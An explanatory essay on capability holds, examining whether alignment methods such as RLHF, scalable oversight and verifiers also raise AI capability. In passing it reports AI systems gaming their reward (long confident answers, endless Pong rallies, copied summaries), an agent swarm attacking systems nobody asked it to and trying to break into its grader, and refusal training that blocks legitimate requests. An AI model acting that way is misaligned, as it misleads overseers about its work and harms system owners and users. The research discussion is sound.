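# Alignment techniques that also raise capability during a capability hold

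## Capability holds and the alignment research meant to fill them

A capability hold is a deliberate stop or limit on the growth of frontier AI capability, meaning what the most advanced general-purpose AI models can do. A company can adopt one voluntarily, or a government can impose one by law. During a hold, companies continue to offer existing models to customers, and researchers continue to study them. Most people who want a hold want it because they believe alignment has fallen behind and needs time. Alignment is the work of making AI models pursue the goals their developers intend.

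Some alignment research makes models more useful as well as better behaved. The methods used to train language models to follow instructions, for example, came largely from alignment work. Doing this kind of research during a capability hold may therefore raise the capabilities the hold is meant to keep constant.

### Building a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a very large amount of text. A training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next word or piece slightly more probable. The model gradually learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. But the resulting model, called a base model, only continues text. Given a question,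 it may answer or it may write more questions, because some documents, such as exam papers, list one question after another.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as good replies to requests. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A lab can post-train one base model many times, and the resulting models can differ greatly in usefulness despite identical pretraining.

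Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known kind of post-training. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they chose. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. People can often recognise a clear explanation or a tactful refusal even if they couldn't write rules for producing one.

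People are too slow to rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model on human preferences. This reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score that estimates how highly a person would rate the answer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. The scores are sometimes wrong, and training tends to reinforce answers that exploit these errors, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the main model may learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being good.

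RLHF also depends on the person being able to tell good work from bad. When a model writes a ten-thousand-line program or a proof that its judge cannot follow, training rewards whatever looks right. Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. One model might list the faults in another's program for a human reviewer, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Alignment researchers want these methods to catch models that are wrong or deceptive. But a judge that catches more wrong answers also helps train the model to give right ones, which makes it more useful.

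### What a hold stops

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of a frontier lab that divides its compute (specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) among three uses. The first is serving customers, which engineers call inference. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and looking for better methods. The third is safety research, which includes alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In Gan's numerical scenario, the lab starts with half its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and the rest serving customers.

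In the scenario, a lab that stops capability research frees half of its compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on inference, so the freed half would go to customers. They like the Simplicity of this rule and regard it as a stopgap. Taken literally, it would also end safety research. Gan's alternative is a "pause with safety", in which the freed compute goes to safety research and customers keep their share. This would raise safety research from 5 to 55 percent of the lab's compute. The second kind of hold raises the problem of capability gains because it includes a great deal of new alignment work.

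Neither version switches off the AI people already use, which people often miss in public debate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the supporter of a pause has to explain that it would slow the training of new models but leave existing ones running.

Other proposals are stricter or looser about research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban both the research and the training that lead to AI far beyond human ability, because a new approach to AI might need much less computing power than the present one, and limits on hardware alone would then fail. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a looser pause that a single company would set for itself. The company might stop only its frontier training runs, or also its small-scale capability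 research. It would move its staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if others did not follow its example. Product work is meant to make a model more useful, so this kind of hold allows some capability gain from the start.

### Why researchers could use the time now

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used to think that slowing AI development made little sense. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, nobody could tell him what researchers would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

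He takes nearly the opposite view of current models, calling them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers do not. His main example of the latter is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the grader, the system that scored their work. This is a form of reward hacking that takes much more initiative than writing an overlong answer, and a 2023 model could hardly have done it.

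Amodei changed his mind about speed for two reasons. After this incident, he fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He also says that AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" and they used it to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

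Any estimate of how much a year or two would reduce the danger is a guess. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of it reduces the danger. In his scenario, the final, most capable model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month would allow. Safety knowledge must therefore halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take at least 17 months. That is within Amodei's year or two, but the productivity figure comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from experiments. If the true figure were half as large, the same work would take almost three years.

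Feedback and oversight would be among the top research priorities during a hold. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a similar admission from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Researchers would therefore most likely spend a hold on techniques they know how to improve, though few expect those techniques to be enough.

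Amodei's argument also links alignment to capability, though he does not dwell on this. If alignment research was poor in 2023 because the models were weak, then capability helps alignment. His essay leaves open whether alignment research in turn adds to capability.

### Pacing and pausing

Amodei argues for "pacing" AI development, by which he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would not have to halt. The term had spread after July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both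 infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, draws much the same distinction. A pause halts progress and later resumes it, perhaps from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as conditions change. Leicht supports pacing but complains that no one knows what it means in practice. It could mean limits on the resources that go into development, safety standards that a lab must meet before it continues, or a cap on how much progress a lab may make in a given period.

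The AI Futures Project wants something much stronger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

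The two sides disagree chiefly about how hard alignment is. Lifland does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. That would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China, which the project puts at four to eight months, is too short to allow this without an agreement. Amodei appears to think that good domestic choices could make the risk very small. His company's first steps, which include delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks, are consistent with that view, but the critic Olle Häggström found them hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but proposes to go slightly slower.

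Both camps also face the difficulty of deciding what researchers may do during the delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "red-lighting" to mean simply halting further progress. A regime that does only this is comparatively easy to describe. It is harder to design one that also permits alignment research, and harder still if it must approve the next step in capability. Carlsmith nonetheless regards alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the key goal of restraint, because he doubts that the world could keep up a halt for decades. He concedes that someone who feared such research would lead to capability breakthroughs could reasonably conclude that a hold should exclude it.

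### A lab that holds for a year

Suppose a lab announces a hold in January. It stops training larger models, keeps its base model unchanged, and assigns its researchers, assisted by several thousand AI agents, to work on feedback and oversight. They collect more careful human comparisons and train a reward model that no longer overrates long, confident answers. They also build AI reviewers that find errors in code that earlier judges missed. Researchers learn little about an oversight method until they train a model with it, so every few weeks the lab repeats post-training on the same base model with the improved feedback. By December the model follows complicated instructions, makes fewer mistakes, and finishes tasks it abandoned or faked in January. It is unclear whether the lab has kept its hold, since it has trained nothing larger but its model is far more useful.

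On Irving's terms, the lab has probably kept the hold, since it promised to stop frontier training runs and did so. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level comes into existence. By that definition, the lab may have broken the hold without any forbidden training runs, if the year's work raised the model above the specified level.

Gan's equations show how easily a plan can miss the problem. Capability F grows at the rate

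dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the lab's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, φ(F) is the boost that the current model gives to research, and ε governs how strongly research responds to compute (at one half, four times the compute doubles the speed). During a pause with safety x is zero, so capability does not grow at all. Safety research has no term in the equation. It adds to a separate stock of safety knowledge, and however much of it the lab does, the frontier stays where it was. This is a reasonable simplification for a paper about deadlines. But in the imagined lab it is the assumption that failed. An inspector enforcing Gan's rule would check that dedicated capability research had stopped and that safety compute was doing safety research, and would have found both in order.

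Whether a lab has kept its promise to hold capability depends on what counts as a capability gain. A model that starts doing what its weights already allowed may have become more capable, or only more willing and reliable. Which kinds of alignment work produce such gains is largely an empirical question, and the answer may be quite different for better feedback than for interpretability. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable". If that is right, a hold cannot allow alignment progress without also allowing capability gains. But if the essay overstates the connection, a careful rule might preserve most of the alignment progress with little gain in capability. It is also unclear whether a lab would find the hold easier or harder to keep if its paused model grew more valuable every month.

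## What counts as a capability gain

In debates about AI, "capability" refers to at least four different things, and a hold could forbid gains in any of them.

### Four meanings of "more capable"

A model's latent ability is everything it could do with the best possible prompting or light training, within a fixed budget of attempts and compute. Latent ability grows when a task that was impossible within that budget becomes possible.

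Elicited performance is how well the model does in ordinary use, usually on one attempt with a standard prompt. It grows when the average score rises under the same conditions. Elicitation means getting a model to show ability it already has, so elicited performance can improve a lot without any gain in latent ability.

Usefulness to customers grows when people would choose the new version over the old one for their own work at the same price. Their choice depends on the model's skill, but also on its tone, its speed and whether it follows the request. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, to those of the GPT-3 base model, which had more than a hundred times as many weights.

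Know-how consists of the methods, data, code and experience that let a lab build a better next model for the same money, or an equally good one for less. It is separate from any particular model. Leike reports that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and that it could later produce a pretty good aligned model within three months by reusing its data and code.

Each of these can increase without the others. A friendlier tone makes a model more useful without improving its mathematics. A cheaper way to train reward models adds to know-how before any model changes. During training, a model can learn a skill that its usual prompts never bring out.

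Latent ability matters most for misuse, because anyone who steals the weights can take their time prompting and retraining the model. Someone more worried about accidents with AI agents would look at elicited performance, since it reflects how an agent behaves by default.

### Latent ability and elicitation

To separate latent ability from elicited performance, researchers give a model the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

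pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will nearly always fail in ordinary use, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. So the chance of success in one try (pass@1) measures elicited performance, and the chance of at least one success in many tries (pass@k for a large k) roughly measures latent ability.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the single-attempt score from 10.3 to 19.8 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent. Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the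 single-attempt gain without training.

Part of the 61 percent may reflect luck rather than latent ability in the base model. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same pattern on easier school mathematics. They took 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. With another small model, much of the early gain came from better formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while the share correct in any format changed much less.

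Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why reward training often works this way. It usually penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, and the best compromise between reward and drift is

q(y) = p(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model finds the correct answer once in a thousand tries, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000, and the model gets it right 96 percent of the time. Anyone who saw only the ordinary scores would think the model had learned something new. But if the base model had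 given the correct answer a probability of zero, no reward could have raised that probability.

A language model gives almost any string of words at least a tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore distinguish capability elicitation from capability creation using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creation enlarges the set. This definition is sensible, but it depends on the budget. Nearly every gain looks like creation if the budget is one attempt, and hardly any does if it is a million. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard for having a capability at all. The model's average performance must stay above a threshold across many questions and prompts, and survive small changes of wording. A skill that appears once in a hundred tries would fail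 that test, but it would still count as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) could bring it out reliably.

Post-training can also create ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the reinforcement learning methods they tested didn't take models beyond what the base model could already do, but that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so a problem the model never solves gives training nothing to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. That paper reports that a curriculum, meaning problems in a planned order, can overcome this obstacle. Du and colleagues also found a modest improvement in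 reasoning after 2,000 further training steps, with correct answers in any format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. This is a score for ordinary answers, though, and doesn't prove that the limit of what the model could do had moved.

Before any training, a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information training has to put into the weights:

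EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

For each training example i, ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. It is small if the model already expected the answer. L is the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example. The sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples, called the excess description length, estimates how much reusable information the model absorbed. If a small amount of information unlocks a broad skill, the skill was probably latent. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, so inspectors are unlikely to apply it to a frontier model soon. But it shows why the distinction between latent and missing skills matters for safety. People with little data or computing power may be able to draw out a latent skill, while teaching a missing one takes more of both.

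### When alignment means doing what the user wants

The word "alignment" is just as ambiguous. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, illustrates this with a chess program, which its programmers intend to win. If alignment means getting an AI to do what its programmers or users intend, a program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable. No experiment could separate the two, because winning more games is what both mean here. By this definition a larger pretraining run is also alignment research, since larger models tend to do what people ask more often, so a hold that exempted alignment research would restrict very little.

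Under Paul Christiano's narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. Learning the employer's preference would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

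Under Christiano's definition of alignment, part of what RLHF does counts as a capability gain, because human comparisons teach a model what people like, which is knowledge. The comparisons also make a base model behave as though it were trying to help, which is much closer to alignment.

Alignment and capability can move in opposite directions if alignment means having no harmful aims. A chess program that learns to win by breaking into its opponent's computer has become more capable and less aligned, while one that plays terribly may have no harmful aims. When a commenter pressed this definition, the chess post's author conceded, with some reservations, that the distinction between alignment and capability becomes relatively clear if alignment means avoiding human extinction from rogue AI.

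The remaining difficulty is measurement. Christiano admits that it is unclear what a "motive" is in an AI, and most tests measure behaviour, which depends on skill as well as aims. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote roughly fifty test questions each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They suspected that the honesty questions tracked capability most closely, because whether an answer is honest depends on what the model knows, which the questions did not account for. Their models did best on honesty, yet made things up freely in conversation.

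Researchers also disagree about which sense to use. According to *The problem with the word alignment*, many mainstream AI researchers count making models more reliable at their tasks as alignment work, while people at the centre of the AI risk community dismiss it as capabilities research labelled as safety. During a hold, two labs could both truthfully say they do only alignment research while doing quite different work.

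### Three alignment taxes

Researchers long assumed that alignment would leave a model weaker than an unaligned one. Askell and colleagues describe this worry as an alignment "tax". They tested one simple technique, a long prompt containing examples of polite, helpful and accurate conversation, and found that it made their small models worse at writing code and their two largest ones better.

Leike widens the term to cover anything lost or spent in aligning a system, and divides it into three types. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. He suggests measuring it by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. For InstructGPT,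 Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having an aligned one ready for release.

Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival. He argues that the tax matters much less for AI that does alignment research, which isn't competing for customers. Suppose the computing for such research cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model. A 1,000 percent tax would raise this to 11 percent, which a lab could afford. He thinks a model that needed 10 or even 100 times the computing might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. One condition is that the tax must not compound from one generation of models to the next.

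During a hold, a lab's alignment researchers could therefore still do their work with slow, expensive, heavily checked models. The lab doesn't need alignment techniques whose capability gains offset the added time and expense. Leike considers delay a bigger problem, because if alignment could not keep up with capability, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expected to be very hard to coordinate. A hold gives alignment research time to catch up.

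Cutting these alignment taxes can itself be a capability gain. A lab that spends a hold making alignment cheaper and faster gains know-how and can bring its next model to market sooner. Leike expects this benefit to run out eventually, because sufficiently capable models will need different alignment techniques.

### Whether the tax can be negative

The technology company AE Studio argues in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that the best outcome is for a model to become more capable because of its alignment properties. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and better at both their tasks and conversation. Even labs with little interest in alignment adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it. AE Studio expects companies to build powerful AI in any case, so it hopes researchers will find safer techniques that offer the same commercial advantage, which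 would give companies a selfish reason to build it safely. It also cites OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and performance, but OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

In the company's survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This result shows how widely the field accepts such research, but it doesn't show that the alignment tax is negative.

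A commenter objected that a technique does not serve both alignment and capability just because people can use it for either. In RLHF, the raters choose what to reward. The commenter doubted that a model would lose capability if a lab told raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness, and thought it might gain some, because users already complain about refusals. On this view, alignment still involves a tradeoff, which labs overlook because the same training run also makes the model more helpful. AE Studio replied that some techniques improve either alignment or capability depending on how a lab applies them, but that others, including RLHF, inherently improve both.

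The commenter's argument is stronger, at least about RLHF. The method's mathematics doesn't favour harmlessness, so what a lab gains from it during a hold depends on what the lab asks its raters to reward. This is mildly good news for anyone designing a hold, because a lab could in principle use RLHF while leaving out some of the helpfulness training.

Another commenter pointed out, and AE Studio agreed, that alignment research might make today's models more useful on average even if very powerful AI remained harder to build safely than dangerously. A negative tax on current products is therefore weak evidence that the safe form of very powerful AI will be easier to build.

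### Five cases

The table shows whether five kinds of work would breach a hold that forbade each kind of gain.

| Work during the hold | Latent ability | Elicited performance | Usefulness to customers | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Chat tuning | No | Yes | Yes | If the recipe is new |
| Fewer invented facts, by abstaining | No | Depends on the scoring | Yes | If the recipe is new |
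| A verifier that checks proof steps | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, for mathematical work | Yes |
| A published training method | No | No | No | Yes, for every lab |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but it probably hides the model's ability without removing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes two earlier studies that suggest this. In one, a little further training exposed skills that researchers had locked behind a password. In the other, a few training steps brought back behaviour that developers had tried to make a model unlearn. Most customers will find the model slightly less useful because it also refuses some legitimate requests, which Leike counts as a tax. A school, however, might buy the model only because it refuses.

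Chat tuning turns a base model into something that answers questions in conversation. Li and Liu class much of instruction following, formatting and style as behaviour that the base model already produces readily, so chat tuning seldom adds latent ability. But it breaches a hold that limits elicited performance or usefulness, almost by design.

Whether reducing invented facts counts as a capability gain depends on the method. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained a model to abstain when it did not know the answer, and its helpfulness on other kinds of request hardly changed. One AI judge's score went from 5.56 to 5.54 out of 10, and another's from 8.62 to 8.61. Such a model may score lower on a test that counts only correct answers, because it gives up its lucky guesses, but it will score higher on a test that penalises errors. A lawyer would find it more useful whichever test is used. If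 the lab instead reduced invention by teaching the model more facts, latent ability would rise as well.

A verifier that judges whether each step of a proof is correct can greatly raise performance by picking out the good attempts, without changing the model that writes the proofs. The base model in the AIME experiment solved 10 percent of problems with one attempt and 62 percent with 256. With a perfect verifier, users would see the 62 percent score, using 256 times as much compute. A hold on latent ability would allow this, at least until the lab had used the verifier in training for long enough that the model could solve problems it had previously failed on every attempt.

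Publishing a training method does not immediately change any model, but it lets other labs copy the method, including labs that have not joined a hold. Askell and colleagues, for example, first trained their reward models on public ratings and corrections from sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so that the models later needed fewer expensive human comparisons. Methods can spread quickly. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was published in 2024, and by 2026 it was typically part of what Zhang and colleagues call the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. Leike thinks researchers should share progress on alignment freely because everyone benefits. If a hold counted know-how as capability, it would have to stop researchers from sharing some of that progress.

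## How reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of alignment research that made AI more useful. Paul Christiano and others developed it to teach AI goals that nobody can write as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI was using it to turn GPT-3 into a product. How much RLHF sped up AI as a whole is far less certain. Guesses range from a few days to about four months, partly because they measure different things.

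### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on examples and has three steps. The first is collecting comparisons, which goes faster if people rank several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

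In the second step, developers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs to minimise

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

Here x is the request, a is the answer the person preferred, b is the other answer, r is the score, and E is the average over all comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly. If one answer scores two points more than the other, it predicts that 88 percent of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. A comparison then adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose that answer and 2.13 if they chose the other.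 Training therefore makes the gap between scores larger where more people agree on the better answer.

The people hired to compare a model's responses often disagree about which is better. In Ouyang et al. (2022), contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns something like the average opinion of the people a lab has hired.

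In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.02, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable costs about 0.14 points.

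*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains why the penalty is needed. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so a main model that drifts too far can get high scores for nonsense. If people judge only the style of an answer, the penalty also keeps the text coherent and on topic. In Ouyang's experiments, a β of 0.01 or 0.02 worked best, and removing the penalty or setting β to 2 both gave poor results.

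This is the same compromise between reward and drift that Li and Liu use to explain elicitation.

### Why preferences help a model that knows no more than before

GPT-3 often failed at tasks it was able to do. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead. InstructGPT, the version trained with RLHF, wrote the story. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. Although the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, French and code made up a tiny part of the RLHF data, so InstructGPT is very unlikely to have learned either from it. GPT-3 could also do such tasks if the prompt was worded carefully.

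Human comparisons carry little information, since choosing one of two answers conveys at most one bit. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons for an assistant at Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022), and all those choices would fit into about 20 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model chemistry or law, but it may well be enough to teach a model already trained on a great deal of both which of its possible continuations people want.

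*LIMA* (2023) turned this idea into the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. The project tuned a model on 1,000 examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early tests mostly measured chat style, which needs only cosmetic changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that superficial changes account for much of what alignment does, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it.

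In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis precise enough to measure by looking for the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of weight changes. On school mathematics, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent.

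They then compared models before and after post-training. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a small open model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, increasing the program size beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. The best score they could find also rose, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, so post-training may have added some ability as well. But the post-training data included training material for the same test, and post-training involved more than RLHF. The experiment is stronger evidence that post-training makes existing ability easy to reach than that it adds no new ability.

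Training on human comparisons has advantages over training a model to imitate good answers, though both can bring out what the model knows. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd word choice, and that it teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Comparisons address mistakes the model actually makes. They can also help it produce better answers than the people it learned from, because people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written. In the same project, people preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones it had learned to imitate.

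### From backflips to InstructGPT

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. With 700 comparisons per task, they nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true score on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring. People judged less than 1 percent of what the AI did, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest.

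"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was motivated by safety. It cites concern about AI whose objectives differ from human values, and presents communicating real goals to AI as a step towards a solution. It also reports an early case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the human comparisons at the beginning of training, an AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

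Christiano had planned to apply the method to language from the start, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a larger team at OpenAI to work on this, and Ziegler and colleagues published its first results in 2019. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. 5,000 comparisons were enough to make it continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 20,000 worked hardly better. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had become "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the article. Contractors had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which made copying an easy way for the models to score well.

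Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their contractors much more closely. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-weight model, trained with feedback, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. At 6.7 billion weights, about a third of the gap between the two methods came from the feedback-trained model writing longer summaries.

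InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly anything OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts. The team trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights this way.

Leike's example of a small model beating a far larger one comes from this project. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples, so good prompting alone would have closed part of the gap. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

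The small model was still less capable than the big GPT-3. It scored 55 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while GPT-3 scored 78 percent. On a standard reading test, it scored 45 and GPT-3 scored 64. Raters preferred the small model because it did what they asked.

The gain also took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' language tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. A lab that had to stop pretraining could still improve its existing models this way.

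### Losses on standard tests, and larger models that gained

The first version of InstructGPT paid an alignment tax. Its scores on several public tests fell below GPT-3's. The team reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This adds a term to the objective, γ · E[log π(z)], which rewards the model for still predicting a pretraining text z well, with γ setting the strength. Ouyang and colleagues report these scores for the 175-billion models, without worked examples in the prompt:

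| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
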